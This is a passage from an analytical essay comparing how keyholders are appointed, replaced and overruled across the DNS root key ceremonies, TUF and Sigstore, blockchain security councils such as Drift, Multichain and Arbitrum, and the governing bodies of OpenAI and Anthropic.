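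These exceptions weaken the officers' power to different degrees. An officer who sends a key has still agreed to the ceremony, but can only watch remotely what the staff do with the card. When signatures are made in advance, the officers approve once and cannot withdraw their approval later, because PTI already has the signatures. Drilling the boxes does not require their approval at all. The procedure applies when officers are "unavailable" and has no separate case for officers who could attend but refuse.

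As far as the record shows, PTI used its wider powers for their intended purpose and then gave them up. IANA (2026) reported that the latest outside audit of the root key, for the period to November 2025, was the sixteenth in a row without an exception, so auditors found none in the pandemic years either. But such audits mainly test whether an organisation follows its own controls, and PTI had changed its rules in April 2020 to allow for the emergency.

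### How far ICANN and the resolver operators check each other

The officers have less blocking power than the threshold suggests. Signing requires three of the seven officers at a facility, so five would have to refuse to block it there. PTI could then use the other facility, so preventing a normal ceremony would take ten of the fourteen officers, five at each site. Even then, PTI could drill the boxes or create a temporary key. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) says PTI can create and publish such a key within 48 hours. If the loss of the existing key is discovered only at a ceremony, Verisign still has enough signatures for at least 33 days.

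PTI cannot make other people's resolvers trust the new key. If the old key still works, PTI can use it to sign the new one, and most resolvers will then accept the new key automatically. Their operators would have to intervene to stop this, so their consent is close to a formality. If PTI has lost the old key, the automatic method fails, and operators should add the new key by hand. They get at least 30 days' notice before PTI starts signing with the new key.

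PTI explains that it could not mark a lost key as revoked either, because revocation needs a signature from that key. Its practice statement, last revised six months earlier, still describes revoking a lost key. The error would matter little in practice, but it shows how an emergency rule can remain unworkable if nobody ever has to use it.

ICANN (2026) warned that resolvers without KSK-2024 might stop finding websites. A single operator who refused the new key would mostly harm their own users, or would have to turn off the signature checks that protect them. A large group of operators could have more influence, because ICANN needs working resolvers as much as they need the root. In 2017, ICANN delayed an earlier key change by a year just because it suspected that some resolvers were not ready. Most of their operators were probably unaware of the problem and did not intend to object.

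Resolver operators can do little more than delay a key change. They can comment on ICANN's plans, but they cannot choose a different key through the normal process, and they do not elect the crypto officers the way some blockchain communities elect their signers. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) counted 12 submissions, some supportive and some with technical concerns, on its proposal to move the root key to a newer signature algorithm. According to Domain Brief, ICANN intends to go ahead with the proposal unchanged, create a new key in 2027 and phase out the current algorithm in 2029.

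Software developers have more influence over which root keys are accepted than most individual operators do. Many resolvers receive new root keys through ordinary software updates. According to DNS-OARC, an association for people who run and study the domain name system, the popular resolver Unbound first included KSK-2024 in an August 2024 release, five months before the key appeared in the root. If the developers of a few widely used programs refused to include a key, ICANN would have trouble introducing it after an emergency. They could also include a key that ICANN had never approved.

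ICANN therefore has almost complete control over who the keyholders are, but considerably less over which key the internet accepts. Resolver operators can see a new key coming, but they cannot detect secret misuse of the existing one, because a forged list would have a valid signature. The officers help guard against such misuse by attending the ceremonies, and anyone who used the modules without them would have to get past locks, cameras and sealed bags. If ICANN acted openly and could call the situation an emergency, the officers could do little to stop it, and the main obstacle would be the resolver operators.

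### The Update Framework counts twice

A resolver receives one signature from the root key and cannot check how many officers approved it. The Update Framework (TUF) instead gives each user's software the list of keyholders, so the software can count their signatures.

*Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers download much of their code from package repositories, so an attacker who breaks into one can send malware to many of them at once. TUF addresses this problem by dividing responsibility among several roles, each with its own keys and, where needed, a threshold. The most important keys can stay offline, where an intruder in the repository cannot reach them. A top-level root file lists the keys and threshold for every role, including the root role itself.

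Sigstore, a free service for signing software, protects its own root this way. A developer logs in with an email account and receives a certificate that links a fresh signing key to that account. Sigstore uses TUF to tell users which authority's certificates to accept. Five people hold Sigstore's root keys, and any three can sign a new root file, provided that the list of keyholders stays the same.

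If the list changes, the new file needs signatures from a threshold of the keyholders on the old list and a threshold of those on the new one. Suppose the list changes from A, B, C, D and E to A, B, F, G and H, and the threshold remains three.

| Who signs the new file | Valid signatures from the old list | Valid signatures from the new list | Does the user's software accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
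| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | No |
| A, B, F | 2 | 3 | No |
| F, G, H | 0 | 3 | No |
| A, B, C, F | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| C, D, E, F, G, H | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Requiring signatures from the old keys stops F, G and H from appointing themselves. Without this rule, anyone could create five keys, list them in a root file and sign it with three of them.

Requiring new signatures prevents the group from locking itself out by mistake. Otherwise, A, B and C could approve the new list even if F, G and H had never received working keys. Once C left, A and B would be one signature short of the three needed for any later change. The requirement means that at least one newcomer must show that their key works before the old list loses its authority.

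Neither requirement gives a keyholder the right to refuse removal. In the last row, the three who are leaving and the three who are arriving make the change without A and B. If the only change is that F replaces E, A, B and C can sign for both lists because they are on both. They need no consent from D or E, and no signature from F. TUF thus protects the group against outsiders and mistakes, but it doesn't protect a minority from any three keyholders who agree.

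The rule also makes the threshold harder to raise than to lower. If A, B and C wanted to raise it to four, they would need a fourth signature, because the new file must satisfy its own threshold. They could lower it to two by themselves, and any two keyholders could then rewrite the list, as with the jointly signed chips.

### Old lists and lost keys

A program that has been offline for a year may have missed several changes of keyholders. TUF requires it to fetch every root file in order and check each one against the file before it. The intermediate files can be expired as long as the last one is current. This is one way to handle the chip in the warehouse if its handover update has expired.

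As with the chips, former keyholders keep some power over software that has not yet received the new list. If C, D and E have left but kept their keys, a program that still has the old list would accept a rival file from them if an attacker could deliver it before the genuine one.

TUF by itself does not prevent such a split. Merrill and colleagues point out that a repository can show different versions of its files to different users. They recommend a public log where everyone sees the same history and outside monitors compare what they receive. A log would expose the rival file, though possibly only after some programs had accepted it.

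The root key of the domain name system changes more slowly, partly because resolvers wait 30 days before they trust a successor. A TUF program accepts a properly signed root file immediately. This helps keyholders remove a stolen key quickly, but it also gives them no waiting period in which to respond if a thief has three keys. The thief can write a new list containing only their own keys, and every program that accepts it will then ignore the real keyholders.

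If three of the five lose their keys instead, A and B can produce only two of the three signatures needed from the old list, so no existing program will accept a replacement for the other three. A three-of-five group can recover from the loss or theft of two keys, but not of three. The keys for day-to-day work continue to function until the root file expires, after which programs should stop trusting updates.

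The remedy is to distribute a new starting copy of the root file by another route, such as a new version of the user's software. The software's publisher would then decide who the keyholders are. The publisher could also ship a different list of keyholders even if nobody had lost a key, so the effective threshold for Sigstore's root depends on how many people can approve a release of the programs that use it.

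### A single head signer

Sigstore publishes the email addresses of the people who sign software, and many developers dislike this. Speranza is a proposed system that hides signers' identities from the public while proving that they had permission to sign. Its repository keeps a separate policy for each software package, with one check for publishing a new version and another for changing the policy. The two checks correspond to an operating rule and an amendment rule, and they need not be equally strict.

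One of the paper's examples is a head-signer policy, in which one person alone approves changes to the list of signers. Suppose a project requires three of five signers to approve each release, but one of the five, the head, controls the list. The head could replace the other four with accounts the head controls and then supply all three approvals, so the effective threshold for a release would be one.

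Giving one person the power to replace signers does not make the group safer against the loss of members. If the head dies or disappears, the remaining four can still publish, but nobody can replace a signer, and if enough of them leave, the group can no longer publish either. Under Sigstore's rule, the same group could lose any two members and still appoint successors.

A small project may accept the risk because its founder already makes all the decisions and asking three volunteers to approve every newcomer takes time. The policy accurately reflects who is in charge there, but it misleads users who see a requirement for three approvals and assume that no single person can get around it.

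Speranza's monitors would not prevent this kind of takeover. They replay every change to the repository's records and approve those that follow the relevant policy, as the head's changes would. Merrill and colleagues also mention Diplomat, an extension of TUF that can lock in a delegation of signing power so that even the repository cannot reverse it. A project could use a similar lock to protect its signers from the head, but a bad appointment would then be harder to undo.

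The head's control may also depend on the company that provides the head's online account. Speranza identifies signers by online accounts, such as Google accounts, so that developers do not have to guard a key for years and can recover access if they forget a password. Merrill and colleagues assume that attackers cannot get into these accounts. But if a provider restores the head's account to the wrong person, that person can choose all the other signers.

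## Blockchain councils that changed their own signers

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that can hold money. Many contracts have an administrator who can change their settings or code. Projects often give this role to a group, sometimes called a security council, through a shared wallet that acts only when enough members have signed. The ledger records each change of signers, so outsiders can often reconstruct what a council did, but not its reasons.

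### The rule in shared wallets

Safe, a widely used shared wallet on the Ethereum blockchain, has one signature threshold for all transactions. Its contract accepts changes to the wallet's owners or threshold only as transactions from the wallet itself, so they need as many signatures as a payment. If a wallet requires signatures from three of its five owners, any three can spend the money, remove the other two owners and lower the threshold to one.

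This avoids the flaw in the vault, where changing the list of keyholders was easier than releasing the contents. But a change to the signers or threshold stays in force, and a single stolen key may then be enough to act for the group. Unlike in The Update Framework, a new owner also doesn't have to sign before being added, so the group can mistype an address and add one that nobody controls.

Owners can also install a module, a program that acts for the wallet without collecting signatures each time. Lewellen describes one that Optimism, another blockchain network, uses to keep its council from getting stuck. It allows inactive members to be removed and keeps the threshold at 75% of those who remain, rounded up. If three members of a twelve-person council with a threshold of nine became inactive, the other nine would all have to agree before the council could act. With the module, the three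 could be removed, and seven of the remaining nine would be enough.

The module helps distinguish a dead keyholder from one who objects, which thresholds alone cannot do. An objector can keep their seat by signing something harmless to show that they still have their key, but a member in hospital or prison cannot, so some people still lose their seats for being unreachable.

Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues (2016) stated early on, in *Strong Federations*, that the rules for changing a jointly run system need as much protection as the system itself. They designed Liquid, a network in which cryptocurrency exchanges jointly guard bitcoin and eight of eleven must approve transfers. They argued that the system can withstand dishonest participants only if its maintenance and its admission of new members can too.

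Under the procedure they planned for software updates, a provider writes the update, and an outside auditor may review it. Each member checks the signatures and signs the update if it approves. Once a supermajority has signed, the provider combines the signatures with the update and sends the package to everyone. Each member checks the package again before installing it. No administrator can force an update on the network, but the provider decides what the members vote on.

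Dilley and colleagues acknowledge that a group of malicious members could reject every update. If updates needed the same eight signatures as transfers, any four members could do this. In case too many members lose the keys to the bitcoin, they suggest a backup address controlled by a majority of participants, members and external auditors. This would rescue the money, but it would also allow a different group to move it, with a lower proportion of that group needing to agree.

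### Drift's five signers

Drift is an exchange for leveraged trading on the Solana blockchain. In spring 2026, any two of the five people on its Security Council could change almost anything about it, including which assets it accepted as collateral and how much users could withdraw. On 1 April, attackers took over the council's administrative powers and stole most of the exchange's funds.

Drift's first statements, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), described a takeover that took weeks to prepare. The company said that the attackers had not exploited a flaw in its programs, and that there was no evidence of stolen seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a wallet's keys. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported the company's initial estimate of the loss, about $280 million. Outside analysts soon settled on about $285 million, and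 Drift later listed $295.7 million in stolen assets. Most of the difference between the last two figures appears to come from $10.4 million in Solana's own currency, which is on Drift's list but not on the one in Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, an anonymous account of the theft.

The attackers had misled two signers into approving transactions whose effect they did not understand. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within a minute or two, but these used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), a security company's reconstruction, combines Drift's timeline with public records. BlockSec infers that the attackers had two approvals by 23 March. On 27 March, the council changed its signer arrangement because a member was changing, and the old approvals became useless. By 30 March, the attackers had obtained two approvals again.

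On 1 April at about 16:05 UTC, the attackers submitted two transactions within seconds of each other. The first proposed transferring administrative control to their own address and recorded one approval. The second added the other approval and carried out the transfer. The attackers didn't need to replace any of the council's five signers, who kept their seats but no longer controlled anything.

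### What the March change did

Published accounts disagree about whether the new arrangement was weaker than the old one. BlockSec reports that it required two of five signatures and had no time delay. According to ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog*, the blockchain security company SlowMist reported the same and added that only one of the five signers was from the old arrangement.

Rekt also reports that the threshold fell from three of five to two. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026) says the move eliminated an earlier time delay. In *Inside the Drift Exploit*, Choudhury (2026), writing for a company that sells security tools, puts that delay at "typically 24 to 72 hours". That sounds more like general practice than Drift's own setting, and neither account shows what Drift's setting was.

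The council's share of the blame depends on the old threshold. If it was three, the two approvals of 23 March were not enough, and the council made the attack possible by lowering the threshold. If it was already two, as BlockSec's account implies, the change of signers interrupted an attack that was otherwise ready, somewhat as a refresh of secret shares would. BlockSec also thinks the change may have helped the attackers afterwards, since signers expect unfamiliar administrative requests while a council is changing.

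Whichever account is right, a threshold of two was low for a group of five. Any two signers could act, and the other three could not block them. If each signer independently has a 20% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least two of five are deceived is about 26%. The chance for at least three is about 6%. For a threshold of nine in a group of twelve, the chance that enough signers are deceived is about one in 16,000. Real signers use similar software and talk to the same people, so a deception that works on one is more likely to work on another. A high threshold therefore protects less than these figures suggest.

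| Date in 2026 | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | The attackers apparently had two approvals | Independent checks of what each signature authorises, and approvals that expire |
| 27 March | The council moved to a two-of-five arrangement with no delay | A threshold of at least three, and outside review of the new settings |
| 30 March | The attackers again had two approvals | The same checks, and an alert about approvals stored for later use |
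| 1 April, 16:05 UTC | Control passed to the attackers | A time delay, with someone able to cancel the transfer |
| The following minutes | The attackers lifted the withdrawal limits and drained the exchange | Limits that even the administrator could not lift immediately |

The last safeguard would have helped even after the council had lost control. c4lvin's *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) points out that the new administrator could list a worthless token, choose the source of its price and remove the withdrawal limits in a single transaction. Drift's code worked as designed, but the design let two signers change every protection at once. Another project, Resolv, had suffered a theft ten days earlier and had no shared wallet for its critical key, so c4lvin considers adding signers only part of the remedy.

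### How long a delay has to be

A time delay would have been the most direct protection, because the attackers could not have hidden the transfer during the delay. Rekt reproduces a comparison of Drift with other Solana projects, in which Jupiter Lend required four of seven signatures and a 12-hour delay, Kamino required five of ten and 12 hours, and Solstice required three of five and 24 hours.

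A twelve-hour delay would probably have been long enough for someone to notice the transfer, but a very short one might not have been. According to c4lvin, Drift first warned users around 18:10 UTC, about two hours after the attackers took control. By BlockSec's count, the 31 withdrawals had taken roughly twelve minutes. A proposal is harder to notice than a theft, so a one-hour delay might have passed before anyone noticed the proposal.

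Someone also has to be able to stop the change. If cancelling a transfer had required signatures from the two deceived members, the others could only have warned users to withdraw their money. That warning would still have helped users a good deal. It would help much less with joint control of AI weights, because an outvoted state would have no deposit to withdraw.

Drift's plans for its relaunch address several of these failures. The company has announced time delays on all critical administrative actions, alerts about suspicious proposals and dedicated signing devices. It will also stop letting signers use the feature that kept their approvals valid. A new council will include people from elsewhere in the Solana industry. Drift calls this council "community-governed", but the announcement doesn't include its threshold or a procedure for choosing and dismissing its members.

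In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security company Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and that the exchange was still preparing to reopen. The attribution supports Choudhury's argument that few small teams could have resisted such an attacker. But a council guarding AI weights would also have to expect a well-funded attacker.

Drift plans to identify the new signers only to people who need to know. This makes the signers harder to target, but it also makes it harder for users to judge whether the signers are independent of each other or to notice when one leaves.

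### Multichain and the missing executive

Multichain was a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. In 2023 it turned out to depend on one man, though it had presented itself as a decentralised network in which separate computers held shares of the keys and signed jointly.

In a closing statement on 14 July 2023, the team said that Chinese police had taken the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May, along with his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The team contacted the people who ran the network's computers and learned that their access had been revoked. According to the statement, all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and he also controlled the company's money.

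On 6 July, more than $125 million in assets left the bridge without the team's authorisation. No one has publicly established who moved them. According to the statement, Zhaojun's sister then transferred some of the remaining assets to her own addresses to protect them, and police detained her too. The team shut the service down because it lacked both the information and the funds to continue. In giving this account, the team had an obvious interest in showing that it was not responsible, but it was also admitting that the shared control it had advertised did not exist.

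Multichain's cryptography may have worked as intended, but whoever controlled the cloud account could reach all the machines, so the effective threshold was one. One party could also paralyse the network, so the arrangement protected against neither capture nor deadlock.

No amendment rule could have repaired it after 21 May, because the people who might have voted for a successor had no access to anything the successor would need. They needed to discover this earlier, for instance by trying to replace a share or restore a server while the chief executive was on holiday. Such a rehearsal costs little compared with the loss, and it tests whether others have the access they need, which a code audit does not cover.

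### Arbitrum's elected council

Arbitrum runs on top of Ethereum and makes transactions cheaper. People who own its token, ARB, can vote on how it is run or delegate their votes. According to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*, they also elect a twelve-member council that can take emergency and ordinary actions. Emergency actions need the approval of nine of the twelve members and have no time delay.

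Arbitrum's *Security Council Election and Membership Management* describes a council of two six-member groups, with one group up for election every six months. A faction that won all six seats in one election would still need three more members to take an emergency action, so it would have to persuade three sitting members or wait for the next election. Blocking an action takes only four members, however, so a faction that won four seats in one election could stop the council from responding to an emergency.

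A newly elected group takes its seats only after the same time delays that apply to other decisions by the token holders. Ordinary changes wait on Arbitrum, pass slowly to Ethereum and wait there again, which takes more than two weeks after the vote. Users who object have that long to move their assets elsewhere.

Arbitrum's constitution lets nine members of the council remove a member early, and the council can fill the vacancy by the same majority. Nine members could therefore replace the three who disagree with them, as in a Safe wallet. Token holders can also remove a member early if at least 10% of the tokens eligible to vote and five-sixths of the votes cast support the removal.

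Token holders can amend the constitution more easily than they can remove a council member. An amendment needs a minimum turnout, or quorum, and more votes for than against. In 2025 token holders lowered this quorum from 5% to 4.5% of eligible tokens because proposals were having difficulty reaching it. A majority too small to remove a member could therefore amend the removal rule first. The strict removal rule protects councillors from a sudden change of opinion, but it gives them no more protection than the amendment rule does if a majority is willing to take both steps.

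### The freeze of April 2026

The council used its emergency power in April 2026 after a theft from KelpDAO, which pools users' deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency. Part of the stolen money was on Arbitrum. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that the council froze about 30,766 ether at 11:26 p.m. Eastern on 21 April. ForkLog (2026) valued the frozen ether at about $71.2 million.

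The council did this by replacing a contract on Ethereum, using the new version to move the money to an address the thief did not control, and restoring the old version. This all happened in a single step, so nobody could intervene halfway. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money. In a public statement that ForkLog quotes, Arbitrum said the council had acted with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity and had not affected other users or applications.

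The result is hard to object to, but the same power would let nine signers move anyone's assets, and the code cannot check whether there is an emergency. The constitution limits when the council may act, and the council must explain its actions afterwards. Nine members who ignored those limits could presumably also replace the contracts used to elect and remove councillors. In practice, nine members are therefore enough to change Arbitrum's rules, even though the constitution gives that decision to the token holders.

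Delays have the same weakness as thresholds, because whoever wants a change can take the route with the shortest delay. More than two weeks' notice of an ordinary change gives no protection if nine signatures can make the same change immediately.

### Whether elections help

Elections change who appoints the keyholders. Drift's signers could move to a new arrangement on their own, and the reconstructions by BlockSec and TRM Labs mention no vote by Drift's token holders. Arbitrum's councillors are elected and can lose their seats if they perform badly, though how effective this check is depends on who votes.

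Turnout is low enough that holders of a small share of the tokens can decide a vote. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, also has a security council. ENS DAO set a quorum of one million tokens, or 1% of the total supply, for an election to that council. At that turnout, a bloc with slightly more than half a percent of all tokens could decide the result. If turnout falls below the quorum, ENS elects nobody, which stops a handful of people from electing a council unnoticed.

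Voting power also tends to become concentrated among a few voters, sometimes by design. *DIP 7*, a proposal to Drift's token holders, would have doubled their quorum from 3 million to 6 million tokens to make decisions more robust. It would also have given delegates the votes of 13 million tokens to encourage participation. If the delegates agreed, they could have met the new quorum twice over on their own. Delegation brings in people who read the proposals, which most token holders do not, but it leaves an attacker with fewer people to win over.

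Votes can also be cheap. In April 2025, someone paid 5 ether, then worth less than $10,000, to rent about 19 million ARB votes in an election to another Arbitrum committee. The tokens were worth millions of dollars. The usual argument that token holders will vote to protect their investment does not apply to renters, who have no stake in the network's future.

Elections offer little protection against the kind of attack that Drift suffered, even when turnout is high and nobody sells their vote. Attackers could still deceive nine honest, popular councillors, and would then act within minutes, weeks before voters could respond.

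The council could also come into conflict with the voters. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a post on Arbitrum's forum, says members are expected to deal with governance attacks, in which somebody uses a vote to exploit the network. It acknowledges that one person may see a legitimate vote where another sees a hostile takeover, and proposes that the test be whether the vote is exploitative, for example because it irrevocably uses up the community's funds. A vote to replace the council would not meet that test, but the council would be applying the test to a vote about itself, and the delay before the vote took effect would give it time to act first.

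Defenders of such councils have a good answer to much of this criticism. They argue that someone has to be able to act without a vote, because software has bugs and thieves move money in minutes, while a vote takes weeks. They see the council's actions in April 2026 as the fair test, because twelve named, elected people used a dangerous power narrowly, reported what they had done and left the decision about the money to others. Compromising nine of twelve signers is also far harder than compromising two of five. An unelected council would have the same technical power, but nobody could dismiss it.

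This is a strong argument for having the council, but a weaker one for giving it unlimited powers. A single use of its powers against a thief whom nearly everyone wanted stopped is little evidence of how members would behave if the voters were trying to remove them.

The council that ENS DAO first set up had much narrower powers. It could cancel a decision that was waiting to take effect, but it could not propose or carry out anything itself. Attackers who took over all its keys could obstruct ENS but not steal from it. Because the council could also cancel a decision to abolish it, ENS allowed anyone to revoke the council's power after two years without its consent.

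Under ENS's succession plan, a newly elected council receives the power to cancel decisions before the old council's power expires, so there is no period without protection. During the overlap, either council can cancel a decision alone, which makes obstruction somewhat easier. The token holders must grant the new council its power in a separate decision, which the old council could presumably cancel if its own power has not yet expired.

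## OpenAI and Anthropic: who can replace the overseers

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that can overrule the company's management, or replace most of the people who can. At OpenAI, its members are the directors of a nonprofit, and at Anthropic they are the trustees of a trust. They act as keyholders by voting. Both groups choose their own successors, whereas an outside organisation appoints the volunteers who guard the internet's root key.

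### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Altman had helped design this structure so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without giving in to market incentives.

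The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors elected and removed one another by majority vote. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders, a majority of four, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had no vote.

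Microsoft and the staff had other ways to apply pressure. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Many held valuable equity, and the crisis endangered OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter.

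Under the rules, the three outsiders could have held out, because they were a majority of the four directors who remained after the dismissals. But if most of the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company that could hardly train or run its models. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

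Replacing these overseers did not require changing the amendment rule. The departing directors agreed to go, and new ones took their seats under the existing rule. A right to refuse removal would not have protected the departing directors, because they already had it. Like the third approver in the chip proposals, whose chips the other two could cut off, they had a veto, but the consequences of using it were too severe.

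In return, the old board got two concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

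Whether this counts as a takeover or a correction depends partly on whether the dismissal was justified. Four people who answered to nobody had put a large company at risk, and the employees, who knew Altman better than most outsiders did, overwhelmingly wanted him back. But many of the employees and investors also stood to lose a lot of money. The board was meant to be able to act against that financial interest, and its decision was reversed the first time it publicly did so.

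### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the equity. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This power comes from a special class of shares and does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, so selling more equity to investors does not dilute it. Delaware law generally requires a class of shares to separately approve any charter amendment that harms its special rights. The other shareholders therefore cannot simply vote the Foundation's power away, whereas the US might be able to do this to its partners in MacAskill's project if states voted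 by equity.

The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a model's risks or stop its release. The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members, so a majority of the board could presumably replace them if they stopped too many releases.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the restructuring because they protect charitable assets in their states. In return for not opposing it, they obtained several commitments. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

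| What someone might want to change | Who can change it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's directors | The Foundation's board | None from outside in the ordinary course |
| The company's directors | The Foundation | Pressure from staff, investors and partners |
| The Foundation's power to appoint them | The company's board and shareholders, with the Foundation's consent | The Foundation's separate vote, and the attorneys general |
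| The members of the safety committee | The Foundation's board | The commitments about its chair and powers |
| The commitments themselves | OpenAI, with the agreement of the attorney general concerned | An elected official who can enforce them |

The attorneys general are the main overseers added since 2023. They cannot choose a director or approve a model, but OpenAI cannot dismiss them, and they have no shares that would lose value in a dispute. The protection they provide depends on their willingness to enforce OpenAI's commitments. Voters elect both of them, and a successor might neglect enforcement or agree to weaker commitments.

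The restructuring did less to separate the overseers from the company. When it took effect, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The commitments required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, which would still leave plenty of overlap. The Foundation could remove the company's directors over a dangerous decision only if many of them voted for their own removal.

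The Foundation's large stake in the company also gives it a financial reason to avoid a confrontation. Its charitable budget depends largely on the company's value, so a dismissal that frightened investors would shrink that budget. Staff can also still leave. The new structure makes the Foundation's legal right to replace the directors harder to remove, but the old board's legal rights were not enough in 2023.

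### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening.

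Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status lets directors put the public interest ahead of profit but does not make them answer to the public. Ordinarily only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore created a special class of stock, Class T, which gives a trust the power to elect and remove some directors.

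The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. At first they could elect one of five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Commenters on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 LessWrong analysis, quoted the charter's deadline for the last step as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The existing directors therefore had some influence over when they would lose their majority, but they could not delay it indefinitely.

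The trustees do not run the company or dismiss its chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that even a trust with a majority of the board seats could not dismiss employees. The directors the trust elects can dismiss the chief executive, because the board oversees that position. If they refused, the trustees could replace them with more willing directors. A crisis like OpenAI's could therefore begin at Anthropic with either the board dismissing the chief executive or the trustees replacing directors.

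Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but need not follow them. The three were outside counsel to Anthropic and helped design the trust, so they know its documents well but are not neutral about them.

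One-year terms make removal easy. If a simple majority decides, three trustees can decline to re-elect the other two without accusing them of anything. Empty seats could reduce the number needed for a majority. Two of the five original trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024, and the LessWrong analysis criticized the trust for not replacing them. If only serving trustees count, two of the remaining three could then have chosen every new trustee. The trust has since filled seats. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that the trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California.

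The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major decisions. According to the LessWrong analysis, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of stock with at least half of the voting power. Five days might be enough to replace directors who supported the transfer, if the trustees already had replacements in mind. The author would have preferred to require notice at a level well below half, since a buyer could gain considerable power with a smaller share.

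### Changing the trust without the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make material changes to the trust or its rights:

| Who must agree | When this route is available | Can the trustees block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | At any time | Yes |
| The trustees and the company's directors | Until the trustees can elect a majority of the board | Yes |
| A supermajority of the stockholders | At any time, with a larger majority required later | No |

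Anthropic calls the last route a "failsafe". It says the trust is an experiment whose designers were unlikely to get everything right the first time, and that stockholders need protection in case the trustees misuse their power. The required majority grows as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expects to need fewer corrections by then and a bad correction would have more serious consequences.

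Critics worry that the trust would have to restrain investors who can abolish it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Suppose the trustees want directors who will delay a profitable but dangerous model. If they know that enough stockholders would respond by changing the trust, they may never elect such directors. The failsafe would then have constrained the trustees without anyone using it, and outsiders would see only a trust that agreed with the company.

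How serious this is depends on the majority required and who owns the stock. A majority that includes every large investor and the founders would be hard to assemble over an ordinary commercial dispute. Such a majority would be easier to assemble if the trustees threatened most of the company's value, as OpenAI's board did, because all the stockholders would have the same reason to act.

The charter protected the trust better than its critics had feared. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that changing the relevant parts required both a special stockholder majority and at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three, the other two would have needed support from two of those three. The analysis concluded that this would protect the trust well against changes to the charter, but perhaps not against changes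 to the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, examined the later charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. It had no provision for other stockholders to override the trust, and converting the trust's stock into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the unpublished agreement. A strict rule in the charter would matter little if the agreement allowed the same result with fewer votes.

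Groups of stockholders that have owned enough stock for long enough can also go to court to enforce the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch describes an initial worry that this was a loophole, then cites an independent person who said that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. AI Lab Watch had not verified this.

There is a good case for some kind of failsafe. Without one, five people who choose their own successors could control most of the board indefinitely, however badly they judged the company's interests or the public's. OpenAI had no formal override in 2023, and its staff and investors overrode the board informally. Unlike an unpublished rule, a published one would at least show outsiders how many people must agree and give the overseers a chance to make their case.

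### The founders' share

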